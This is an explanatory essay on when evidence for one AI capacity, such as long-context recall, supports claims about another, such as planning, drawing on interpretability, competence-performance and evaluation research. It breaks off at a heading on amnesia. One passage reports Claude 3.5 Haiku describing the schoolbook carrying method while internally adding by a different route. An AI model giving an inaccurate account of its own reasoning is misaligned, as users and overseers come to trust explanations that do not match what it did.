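# Whether evidence for one cognitive capacity in AI systems supports claims about linked capacities

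## Capacities, tasks and mechanisms

Evaluations of AI systems mostly test one ability at a time. Developers publish separate scores for finding information, writing code and answering exam questions. Readers often want to know about an ability that nobody tested, so they infer it from the abilities that were tested. Psychologists have long asked when such inferences are sound in people and animals. The same question now arises for large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

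In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, announced Claude Opus 4.6 and reported its result on a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which experimenters hide a short piece of information (the needle) in a very long text (the haystack) and ask the model for it. On a version with eight needles and a text of about a million tokens, or word-pieces, Opus 4.6 scored 76%, against 18.5% for an earlier Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also wrote that the new model "plans more carefully", but did not offer the score as proof of this. Suppose a manager reads that the model can find one clause in thousands of pages and concludes that it can plan her six-month project. She might well be right about a human assistant, since people who remember well can usually also plan. Whether the score supports the same conclusion about the model depends on what "recall" and "plan" refer to here,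 and on whether anything inside the model links the two.

### Performance and capacity

Performance is what a system does on a given task on a given occasion, such as scoring 76% on that test with those prompts. A capacity is what the system can do across a range of tasks and conditions. Cognitive scientists call this the distinction between competence and performance. It goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it.

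Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction without referring to knowledge, so that it applies to machines. They define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capacity more practically, as a stable pattern of performance over groups of test items that share similar conditions. These groups cut across benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), because two items in the same benchmark may require different operations. The two definitions differ on a model that would succeed under conditions nobody has yet tried. Millière and Rathkopf can credit it with the capacity, but the practical definition gives no basis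 for doing so, because no pattern of performance has been observed.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, on either definition, passing one test does not establish a capacity and failing one does not refute it. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Hu and Frank on whether models track grammar. One method was to ask the model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The other was to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two strings. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did. Answering a question about sentences is an auxiliary demand, something the test requires besides the capacity it is meant to measure.

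The opposite error is to credit a system with a capacity it lacks because it succeeds at a task. Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, but he was responding to cues his owner gave unconsciously. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz use the story as a warning for AI research in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (2025). A milder version of the problem appears in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), where strong models did reasonably well on ordering problems up to a certain complexity but did not show competence across the whole family of problems. A better score may mean only that a model succeeds on a wider range of problems.

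### Same answers, different mechanisms

Suppose two programs add numbers. The first looks up each answer in a table of 10,000 entries, which covers every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. The second adds the digits column by column from the right, carrying when needed, until no digits remain. Both would get a perfect score on a test of two-digit addition, but the first would fail on 100 + 1 because its table has no entry for that sum.

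The two programs perform equally well on the test but differ in capacity and in mechanism, meaning the parts and operations inside a system that produce its behaviour. Millière and Rathkopf use this contrast to explain what competence requires. A table of memorised problems is not competent at addition because it cannot solve new ones, while a network with a general procedure could be competent, even if no human adds that way.

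A system can also fall between memorising answers and learning a general method. *Learning to Execute* (2014) is a study of neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted in training rather than from rules that someone wrote. It describes how a network might memorise all two-digit sums and then add longer numbers two digits at a time. This works for 1210 + 1325. For 1250 + 1375, it gives 12 + 13 = 25 and 50 + 75 = 125, and a network that drops the carry outputs 2525 instead of 2625. Such a network could get a respectable score without having learned to add. The researchers could not tell how far their own network worked this way, because their test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems.

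Researchers can now sometimes look inside a network and check which mechanism it uses. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 makes 2. At first it seemed only to memorise its examples, but with further training its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply. Nanda and colleagues later found that such a network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small changes in a network's settings lead to qualitatively different algorithms from the same training data, and that some networks run several in parallel.

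The mechanisms in large models are even messier. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates a sum of about 92, another works out from the final digits that the answer ends in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying. Queloz and Beckmann take this as a case where the capacities to do a sum and to explain it are both present but not integrated. A teacher who heard this explanation from a pupil could reasonably assume that the pupil had done the sum that way, but the same assumption about this model would be wrong. The manager with the needle score is making the same kind of inference.

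### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer receives text as tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or groups of digits, and handles each token as a single symbol. The word "strawberry" may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) therefore suggests that a model that miscounts the word's letters has something closer to a perceptual limitation than a cognitive one. The way a model splits digits into tokens can also interfere with arithmetic. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of 100,100,100 + 999,999 and report that splitting numbers from right to left can greatly improve the results.

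The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and feed-forward neurons. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Feed-forward neurons (a block of them is often called an MLP) work on one position at a time, combining the information there and adding associations learned in training. Given "Michael Jordan plays", attention heads bring the relevant information to the last position, and feed-forward neurons supply the link from Michael Jordan to basketball. Every component adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers use as input. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for each possible next token, outputs one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

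Experiments on recall depend on the distinction between where an attention head reads and what it writes. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives the example of a head that reads at the words "Eiffel Tower" and writes a signal for "Yuki", the name that answers the question. An experimenter who records only where heads read can easily pick out the wrong heads.

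The model's weights are the strengths of the connections between all these parts. Training sets the weights, and conversations don't ordinarily change them. Information specific to the current conversation must therefore be in the input, whose maximum length is called the context window. While processing the input, the model also keeps a cache of intermediate results for its attention heads. *Learning to Remember* (2026) treats this cache as session memory and locates more durable facts in the weights, particularly those of the feed-forward layers. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) likens the context window to working memory and calls language models "natively stateless", meaning that each new session starts from the weights alone unless a separate store is added.

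### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is the subset of a network's components that accounts for its behaviour on one task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an invented example, a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two words by raising the probability of "Prize". Nothing else in the network matters for the task. Real circuits are much less tidy, and researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest sufficient set of components.

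One circuit can serve several tasks. Queloz and Beckmann report a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, uses the same 28 feed-forward neurons in layer 18 for plain sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model turns the month into a number, adds, and converts the result back to a month in later layers. In this model, success with months is some evidence of success with weekdays, because the same neurons do the adding in both. Claude seems to have no such shared mechanism for adding and for explaining addition.

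Experimenters use ablation to find out which components an ability depends on. They disable or replace components and see which abilities suffer. The crudest form sets a component's output to zero, and a somewhat gentler one sets it to the component's average output over many inputs. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Chan and colleagues object that both forms push the network too far from any state it could actually reach. The damage might then come from the unusual state rather than the loss of the component.

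Activation patching is more targeted than ablation. Activations are the values that a model's components produce during a run, and patching overwrites some of them with values from a different run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an experiment on how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites the output of one feed-forward layer with the saved values, and checks whether probability has shifted from "Rome" towards "Paris". She repeats this for each of the other layers. Since both prompts are English statements about a landmark's location, any shift must come from the part of the model that processes the landmark. Ablating the same layer might also have disturbed the model's processing of English.

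Copying activations from a spoiled prompt into a good run shows what the behaviour needs, while copying in the other direction shows what is enough to restore it. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, spoiling either the head or the neuron stops the model from answering "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output brings the answer back, but restoring only the head's output does not, because the neuron still lacks the input from "Peace".

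Networks also have redundant components, which makes negative results hard to interpret. When experimenters disable certain attention heads, backup heads take over, and in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these compensated for about 70% of the loss. Chen and colleagues, whose work Queloz and Beckmann discuss, searched the older model GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit sufficient for one task and found several with little overlap. An ablation that changes nothing therefore does not show that the component was unused.

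### Three senses of recall, two of planning

"Recall", applied to a language model, covers at least three capacities. One is fact recall, in which the model answers from information that training stored in its weights, as when it completes the sentence about the Colosseum. Another is in-context recall, in which the model retrieves or copies information from the current input. Needle tests measure this second capacity. These two look alike from outside because in both cases the model gives a correct answer about text it has processed.

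Disabling certain attention heads can impair a model's in-context recall while leaving its recall of facts largely intact. Gema and colleagues disabled 50 heads in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. On a needle test that requires the model to work out answers from the meaning of a hidden sentence, its score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) fell from 0.401 to zero. Performance on simple sums and questions such as "Which country does Paris belong to?" stayed near its original level. Disabling randomly chosen heads lowered the needle score only slightly. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other models, where fewer than 0.1% of the heads carried out in-context retrieval and disabling them left scores on knowledge tasks almost unchanged. Neither experiment shows whether some other damage would impair fact recall but spare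 in-context recall.

Episodic memory is memory of particular events in the system's own past, like a person's memory of last Tuesday's meeting. Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list five properties that set it apart in people and animals: it lasts, its owner can reason about it explicitly, it can form after a single exposure, it concerns one particular occasion, and it keeps the context, such as when and why the event happened. In-context recall does not last but has the other four properties. Memories stored by further training of the weights last, but a single exposure is not enough to form them. Notes in an external database also last but usually leave out most of the context.

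The boundaries are less clear in practice. Developers of AI agents (systems that act over many steps) often save records of past events outside the model and fetch them when needed. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that retrieved documents have to go into the prompt before the model can use them. The same is true of these records, so "remembering" last week's work becomes in-context recall of a note about it. Researchers also look for episodic features within a single input. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) studies memory for order and calls it "episodic-like", which seems suitably cautious.

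"Planning" has at least two senses. A model can write out a plan in text, either as a list of steps for the user or as intermediate reasoning before an answer. In latent planning, which does not appear in the text, the model internally represents a later output before producing it and uses that representation to choose the outputs that lead to it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for latent planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word, and it must also cause the model to produce a context that fits it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", a model meets both conditions if its representation of "accountant" causes it to produce "an" and then "accountant". "The capital of Texas is Austin" does not meet the second condition. The model may well represent Austin as soon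 as it reaches "Texas", but it would produce "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation does not affect the words before "Austin". Decoding a future word from the activations is not enough either, because one could do that with a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise requires that suppressing the representation change the words leading up to the planned word.

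"Planning" may have more senses than these. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls planning behaviour a broad term with many facets, and separates looking ahead from being aware of alternative branches. Plans also vary widely in how far ahead they reach. Choosing "an" because the next word will be "accountant" requires looking one word ahead, while planning a six-month project requires ordering the work, setting a budget and revising the plan when something goes wrong.

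Recall has three senses and planning has two, so "it recalls, so it can plan" could be any of six inferences. The manager infers from in-context recall that the system can write out a plan in text, and her evidence comes from a single kind of test. Even for recall, that evidence is narrower than it looks. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) reports that recent models have largely saturated the plain needle test, but still rely on matching words and do much worse when the relevant information is plentiful and scattered, as the papers of a six-month project tend to be.

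## The argument from one capacity to another

The manager who reads a needle score and concludes that the model can plan her project has skipped several steps. Let A be the capacity that somebody has tested and B the capacity she cares about. Written out in full, her argument is:

1. The system has A.
2. In some reference group, such as adult humans, A and B go together.
3. They go together because of a certain link between them.
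4. That link holds in this system.
5. The system has whatever else B needs.

So the system probably has B.

The needle score is evidence for the first premise only. She takes the other four from her experience of people, probably without noticing. Even if each premise were 90% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%. If any premise is false, A is no longer a reason to expect B, though the system might still have B for some unrelated reason.

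### How each premise can fail

The system may not have A, even if it passes a test for A. A lookup table for two-digit sums gets a perfect score but cannot add, and a model can pass a plain needle test by matching words. The meaning of A can also easily shift between premises. In people, planning seems to draw on memory of their own past, whereas the needle test measures in-context recall. If the first premise is about finding a clause in a contract and the second is about remembering last summer, the conclusion does not follow.

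A correlation between A and B in one sample may not hold across the reference group. A school that tests two classes, one of which had good teachers in both maths and music, will find that the two abilities are correlated, but another school may find no correlation. The reference group doesn't have to be human. The manager would learn more about a new model from the needle scores and project plans of thirty earlier models than from all the people she has worked with, although thirty is a small sample.

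The pattern can be real even if the explanation for it is wrong. Schoolchildren with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Someone who thought bigger feet helped with reading would wrongly expect adults with bigger feet to read better too.

Two capacities that are linked in people may not be linked in an AI system. A pupil who can explain how she did a sum usually did it that way, but Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by one method and describes another. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) defend the reasoning abilities of language models, but they see no particular reason why processes that vary together in people should do so in systems with such different origins.

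Finally, B may need something that A does not. The neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for plain sums also add months, but the model must first convert the months into numbers and then convert the result back into a month. A model with the same neurons but no way to make these conversions would fail at calendar problems even though it was good at sums.

### What the different links license

"Linked" can mean several things, and they support quite different conclusions.

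| Link | If the system has A | If the system lacks A |
|---|---|---|
| A includes B by definition | It has B | Little follows, because some other part of A may be missing |
| A depends on B | It has B | Little follows, for the same reason |
| B depends on A | B is possible, and somewhat more likely | It lacks B |
| Shared mechanism | B is more likely, if the system has whatever else B needs | B is less likely, unless the missing part serves only A |
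| Common cause | B is more likely, but only because A is a sign of the cause | B is less likely, for the same reason |

Inclusion is the safest link between capacities because reading their definitions is enough to establish it. Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning to include representing a later word before producing it. Showing that a model does latent planning therefore also shows that it represents later words, and this inference does not depend on facts about people.

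Whether one capacity depends on another varies with how a system performs the task. A child who adds 4,827 and 3,196 in columns must be able to add 7 and 6, but a program that looks up whole answers in a table need not be able to. So one can safely claim that capacity A depends on capacity B only when one knows which method the system uses for A.

People tend to overestimate what they have learned when the capacity they tested is a prerequisite for the one they are inferring. Suppose that no model can plan a project without in-context recall, that 90 models out of 100 have such recall, and that 18 of the 100 can plan. Before testing, a given model has an 18% chance of being able to plan. If it has recall, the chance rises only to 18 in 90, or 20%, because the test has ruled out only the ten models that lack recall, none of which could plan. If it lacks recall, the chance falls to zero.

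The formula for this case is P(B given A) = P(B) / P(A), so A is only weak evidence for B when A is common. If only 30 of the 100 models had recall, finding recall in a model would raise the chance that it can plan from 18% to 60%. Recent models mostly score near the maximum on the plain needle test, so the manager's situation is much closer to the first case than to this one.

A shared mechanism and a common cause can produce the same correlation between capacities A and B. One way to tell them apart is to change A and see whether B changes too. If large models do well at both only because they are large, a model's score on A tells someone who already knows its size nothing more about B, and extra training on A will raise its score on A but not on B. If A and B use the same mechanism, training that improves the mechanism should improve both.

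### How much the mechanism is worth

Usually nobody knows whether the mechanism for A also serves B in a given model, but an uncertain link still counts for something. Suppose that a model has A, and that B is 90% likely if A runs on the shared mechanism and 30% likely if it does not. The first figure is below 100% because B may need something else. The second is above zero because the model may do B in some other way. If the chance of the shared mechanism is 20%, the chance of B is

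0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, or 42%.

If the chance of the shared mechanism is 80%, the chance of B is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, or 78%.

These invented numbers show how two people can agree about a test score but disagree sharply about what follows from it. Here, each ten-point increase in confidence that the mechanism is shared raises the probability of B by six points. An experiment inside the model can therefore be more useful than another test of A. Suppose a result is four times as likely if the mechanism is shared as if it is not. Someone who starts at 20% confidence in a shared mechanism should move to 50% after seeing that result, which raises their probability of B from 42% to 60%.

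Finding A in a system supports the claim that it has B only if B was less than 42% likely before the finding. The mechanism matters a great deal here only because the invented figures, 90% and 30%, are far apart. If models usually find some way to do B, so that the 30% should be 85%, the probability of B is between 85% and 90% whatever the mechanism.

### When a machine's output matches a person's

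If a machine shares the mechanisms behind human behavior, capacities that go together in people should go together in the machine too. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that human-like behavior, even over a wide range of tasks, doesn't show that a machine works like a person. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for taking human-level output as evidence of human-like processes and then explaining the machine with the theory that explains the person.

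Da Pelo and colleagues' main case is Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that Binz and colleagues trained further on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, containing more than ten million human decisions. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and Binz and colleagues present it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues object that Centaur was trained to match human choices, so we should expect it to match them whatever its internal processes are.

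One of the experiments, the two-step task, is directly relevant to planning. A player chooses between two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Each alien's chance of doing so changes gradually during the game. If a rocket flies to its unusual planet and the player finds treasure there, a player who repeats whatever choice led to treasure will take the same rocket again, but a player who thinks about the routes will switch, because the other rocket usually goes to that planet. People's choices show a mixture of both strategies.

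Da Pelo and colleagues gave five other language models a description of how rewards might work in the game, without training them on the human data. Over 300 decisions, these models predicted human choices about as well as Centaur reportedly does, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison is loose because the researchers estimated the five models' probabilities by asking for the same choice 150 times, while Centaur's figures come directly from its token probabilities. They ask readers to treat the result as descriptive. They also report that models without Centaur's special training can reach high similarity to human brain scans.

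Da Pelo and colleagues then checked Centaur's design against theories of how people play the game. According to those theories, a player must learn from each reward as it arrives, combine the odds of each route with the value of each planet, and keep information in mind between the choice and the outcome, in a memory that holds only three or four items. They credit Centaur only with keeping the information, so it gets a sixth of the available points.

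This is a good reason not to infer human processes from Centaur's success, but a weaker reason to deny that Centaur can plan. The argument from A to B needs a mechanism that serves both capacities in the machine, but it doesn't have to be the human one. A player with unlimited memory could still plan. Treating every non-human method as a lack of competence is also an error, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. Da Pelo and colleagues also don't credit Centaur with combining routes and values, because it has no explicit mechanism for doing so. But training can produce procedures that nobody built in, as it did in the networks that learned to add on a clock face. Only experiments on the model's internals could show whether that happened here.

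### Does success count before anyone finds a mechanism?

A stricter rule would count behaviour as evidence only when there is independent reason to think that the system has a suitable mechanism. Under this rule, the manager could conclude nothing from the needle score until somebody had looked inside the model. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) calls this rule the overattribution heuristic, because it is meant to protect people from their habit of attributing minds too readily.

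Rushing argues that the rule has an absurd consequence once one states it exactly. Let H mean that the system has the capacity, E that it passes the test, and M that it has the mechanism (Rushing speaks more broadly of a "theoretical feature"). The rule then amounts to four conditions:

- P(H given E) = P(H). Taken alone, a pass changes nothing.
- P(H given E and M) > P(H given M). In systems with the mechanism, a pass makes the capacity more likely.
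- P(H given not-E and not-M) < P(H given not-M). In systems without the mechanism, a failure makes the capacity less likely.
- P(H given E and M) > P(H given E). Among systems that pass, those with the mechanism are more likely to have the capacity.

Together these imply that P(M given not-E) > P(M given E), so failing the test is a better sign of the mechanism than passing it. Rushing illustrates this with a trash can that does not answer our questions. By this rule, its silence should make us more inclined to think that it grasps what words refer to, and an undergraduate's answers should make us less inclined to think that she does.

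For example, suppose that 90 systems pass a planning test and 90 fail. Among the systems that pass, 90% of those with the mechanism can plan, as can 30% of those without it. Among the systems that fail, the figures are 70% and 10%. Systems that pass are therefore more likely to be able to plan than systems that fail, both among those with the mechanism and among those without it. But the first condition requires the two groups to include equal numbers of planners, which is possible only if more of the systems with the mechanism fail than pass. If 30 of the passing systems have the mechanism, 27 of them can plan, as can 18 of the other 60, for a total of 45. For the failing systems to include 45 planners too, 60 of them must have the mechanism. Then 42 of those 60 can plan, as can 3 of the remaining 30.

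Rushing attributes the strict rule, that passing a test leaves the probability of a capacity exactly where it was, to the linguists Bender and Koller, to a later paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues that described language models as "stochastic parrots", and to the psychologist Gary Marcus. In the passages Rushing quotes, Bender and Koller ask for extra care in devising tests. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that a model trained only on text never had access to meaning. Marcus complains that people overinterpret success at video games and recommends harder tests. None of them states the strict rule, so it looks like Rushing's reconstruction. Pavlick, whom Rushing cites for a weaker version, comes closer. She writes that successes and failures "tell us little" until we understand the mechanisms, though her question is whether language models can serve as models of human language.

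The critics' best reply is to replace the claim that a pass changes nothing overall with the claim that it changes nothing in a system that lacks the mechanism. Suppose that a capacity requires a certain mechanism, and that 50 systems out of 1,000 have it. Of these, 45 pass the test. Of the other 950, 285 pass by some shortcut. A system that passes has a 14% chance of having the mechanism (45 out of 330), compared with 5% before the test. A system that fails has a chance of less than 1%. Passing is now better evidence of the mechanism than failing, as it should be, and the critics can still say that a system that passes probably lacks the capacity.

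Rushing anticipates that critics might retreat to roughly this position, that a pass is only very slight evidence, and argues that they would then face a dilemma. Either the strange result about failure returns in most cases, or nearly every system must pass the test, which would make sophisticated behaviour commonplace. But in Rushing's proof, the strange result does not follow if the test reveals very little about one of the two groups, the systems with the mechanism or those without it. Critics can accept that the test reveals very little about systems without the mechanism, because they have held that view all along.

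With this reply, the caution still holds, but so does Rushing's main point that behaviour is evidence even before anyone has found a mechanism. The strength of that evidence depends on how often systems without the mechanism pass. Rushing recommends considering several accounts of what might cause the behaviour, weighing each by its probability, and revising those probabilities when a system does something unexpected. The calculation that gave 42% and 78% applies this weighting to two such accounts.

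### From failure to absence

People also run the argument in reverse, concluding from a failure at A that the system lacks B. Rushing points out that if failures count against a capacity, successes must count in its favour, because the possible changes in probability, weighted by how likely each is, must cancel out. If a system has a 90% chance of passing, and a pass would raise the probability that it has B by one percentage point, a failure must lower it by nine. Failure is therefore strong evidence against B when the system was expected to pass, but weak evidence when nearly every system fails.

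The reverse argument infers that a system lacks A because it fails a test of A, and then that it lacks B because it lacks A. *Deflating Deflationism* describes a common version of the first inference. If a pupil does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests, the tutor may reasonably wonder whether she memorised the questions. Critics of language models reason the same way when a small change to a task sharply lowers a model's score. The inference is sound as long as nothing else explains the failure equally well, but often something does. For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know it was Noah, because they don't notice the switch.

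For language models, Millière and Rathkopf group the other explanations under three headings. The most familiar is an auxiliary demand, such as having to answer questions about grammar in a grammar test. Such demands can make comparisons with people unfair. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences. Lampinen noticed that the models were tested without any of the instructions, practice and feedback that the people had received. Once the prompt included a few examples, the models did as well as the people or better.

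A model may also have too little computation to reach the right answer. Geiping and colleagues built one that can repeat a block of its internal processing as many times as the experimenter chooses. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. With the same weights and question, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

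One mechanism may also interfere with another. In the networks that learned clock arithmetic, a general method for adding was already in place while test scores were still poor, because memorised answers interfered with it until further training removed them. A tester who stopped before then would have concluded that the network could not generalise.

In all these cases, the cause of the failure lies outside the parts of the system that produce its successes. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary when it causes failure in this way. One cannot always recognise such a demand just by reading the test, because something trivial for a person may be hard for a model.

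### Counting letters

Letter counting is the standard example, because a transformer receives tokens rather than letters. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on it in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, before studying shopping agents. Each model answered five questions, such as how many r's are in "raspberry" and how many w's are in the made-up word "waspbewwy", 100 times each with reasoning off and 100 times each with it on. Overall accuracy was 80.3% with reasoning off and 99.3% with it on.

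The most striking result came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which counted the w's in "waspbewwy" correctly in none of 100 attempts with reasoning off, but was right every time with reasoning on. A tester who used only the first setting would have reported that the model could not count letters in that word.

Most of the difference seems to come from spelling. When a model writes a word out letter by letter, the letters become separate items in its input, and it can count them. Even with reasoning off, two Claude models did this in their visible answers in at least 87% of cases, and they never made a mistake. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version almost never did so with reasoning off, and they improved considerably when reasoning gave them a place to spell. This pattern describes what six models write, not what they compute internally. Hidden letters cannot fully explain the errors, since GPT-5.4 with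 reasoning off still found the five b's in "baspbebbby" 90 times out of 100.

In the same data, GPT-5.4 with reasoning off was right about "raspberry" 95 times out of 100. Questions about berries and r's have been famous for years, and Halimeh and colleagues treat "raspberry" as an item that models may have memorised. The "raspberry" score may therefore overstate how well the model counts, even though the "waspbewwy" score understates it.

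### The dispute over unfamiliar alphabets

Deciding what counts as auxiliary is harder when people disagree about what the task requires. In 2023 Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave OpenAI's GPT-3 letter-string analogies such as "If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?" Most people answer i j k m. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most problem types, and the researchers concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

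Hodel and West suspected that GPT-3 was repeating its training data. In *Response* (2023) they set similar problems in a shuffled alphabet, printed above each question, that began x y l k w b f z t n and ended p d i c s e. If b f z t becomes b f z n in this alphabet, then p d i c should become p d i s, because the last letter is replaced by the one that follows it. People did much better than GPT-3.

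Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using alphabets with 2 to 20 letters moved and alphabets made of symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all alphabets, people got 75% right and GPT-4 got 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell as the alphabets became stranger. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the robustness of human analogy-making.

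Webb and his co-authors replied that a shuffled alphabet also tests counting. They argued that to see how far apart two letters are, one has to work out their positions in the list, and language models count badly. In their 2025 paper, they tested a version of GPT-4 that can write and run code. GPT-4 without code solved 21.7% of the shuffled problems. The version with code did about as well as people, and it used the code only to turn letters into positions. When told not to run code, the same version solved only 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code. In a separate check, GPT-4 correctly named the distance between two letters of the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time.

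Lewis and Mitchell deny that the task requires counting letter positions. They argue that a solver can see which letter comes after t without knowing that b is the sixth letter, and needs only the idea of a next letter. They had checked that the models had this idea. When asked directly for the next letter in a rearranged alphabet, GPT-4 was always right, even for letters that had moved. When asked for the previous letter, it was right at least 97% of the time. Lewis and Mitchell add that counting positions goes against the spirit of these puzzles, which Douglas Hofstadter devised to study general mechanisms of analogy, not arithmetic with letters. Webb and colleagues grant that the code turns an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, but point out that people also solve new problems by recasting them as old ones.

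The two groups disagree partly because they checked different skills. GPT-4 can name a letter's neighbour but cannot reliably name the distance between two letters. The counting explanation is convincing for the problems in Webb and colleagues' test that involve jumps of two letters, but less convincing for single steps, which GPT-4 could take when asked directly. Millière and Rathkopf lean towards the counting explanation. They think people must also keep track of how many steps to take, but find it easy because they can look back at the printed alphabet.

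*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) gives more detail on where such failures arise. Its experiments included problems in the ordinary alphabet where the first letter of a string moves back by one, so that b c d becomes a c d. After two worked examples, Google's open model Gemma got the unchanged last letter right every time but the changed first letter right only 23.6% of the time. It had little trouble with the equivalent problem where the letter moves forward. Gemma seems to have had difficulty going backwards through the alphabet rather than seeing the analogy, though a model could also get the last letter right simply by copying it.

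Lewis and Mitchell also gave models grids of digits with one cell missing and asked for the missing digits. When the gap moved from the bottom right corner to a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine positions. The task involves no alphabet, so difficulty counting through one cannot explain the drop, and anyone who attributes it to another auxiliary demand has to identify that demand.

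The models in this dispute are old, and newer ones may do better. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review of the field, reports a study by Musker and colleagues in which Claude 3 matched people on one kind of analogy while GPT-4 and a large Llama model did not. The review warns against generalising from a single set-up. The evidence suggests that poor counting explains a good part of GPT-4's trouble with shuffled alphabets, and that its analogical reasoning was still more fragile than people's.

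### When failure is good evidence

Failing a test is stronger evidence that a system lacks a capacity when systems with that capacity rarely fail the test. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having capacity A, and models without A fail the test 90% of the time. If auxiliary demands cause 40% of models with A to fail, a failure lowers the probability that the model has A from 50% to 31%. If only 5% of models with A fail, a failure lowers that probability to 5%.

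The tester's job is to lower that 40%. One way is to pair the test with a control that makes the same demands without requiring the capacity, as Lewis and Mitchell did when they asked for the next letter. The control has to match those demands closely, and theirs did not cover jumps of two letters. Another way is to supply the piece suspected to be missing and see whether the score recovers, as Webb and colleagues did with code. If it doesn't, that piece was not the problem. Changing the wording, adding examples and allowing more reasoning also help. A failure that persists after these changes is much stronger evidence that the system lacks the capacity than the first failure was.

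Some of these changes also alter the system being tested. For someone choosing what to use, GPT-4 with the ability to run code and GPT-4 without it are different systems. If the manager's product cannot run code, the success of a version that can doesn't show that her product will succeed, even if it settles a scientific question about the model.

Even when a system has been shown to lack A, we can safely infer that it lacks B only if B depends on A in that system. A child who cannot count three letters will not be able to do long division, because children learn division through counting. GPT-5.4's mistake with "waspbewwy" does not support the same conclusion, since long division does not require the model to find letters inside tokens. The manager's case is less clear. Suppose the model had failed the needle test, and kept failing when the testers changed the wording and allowed more reasoning.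 If her plan depends on details scattered through thousands of pages, and the model can access them only through its input, that failure would be strong evidence that it could not plan her project. If the model can search the files and read one page at a time, the failure would be much weaker evidence.

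## Links found in people, and whether they carry over

The second premise of the manager's argument is that recall and planning go together in people, and the third is that some link between the two explains why. Psychologists have studied a closely related pair of capacities, remembering one's past and imagining one's future. Much of their evidence comes from people with amnesia.

### Amnesia and the imagined future

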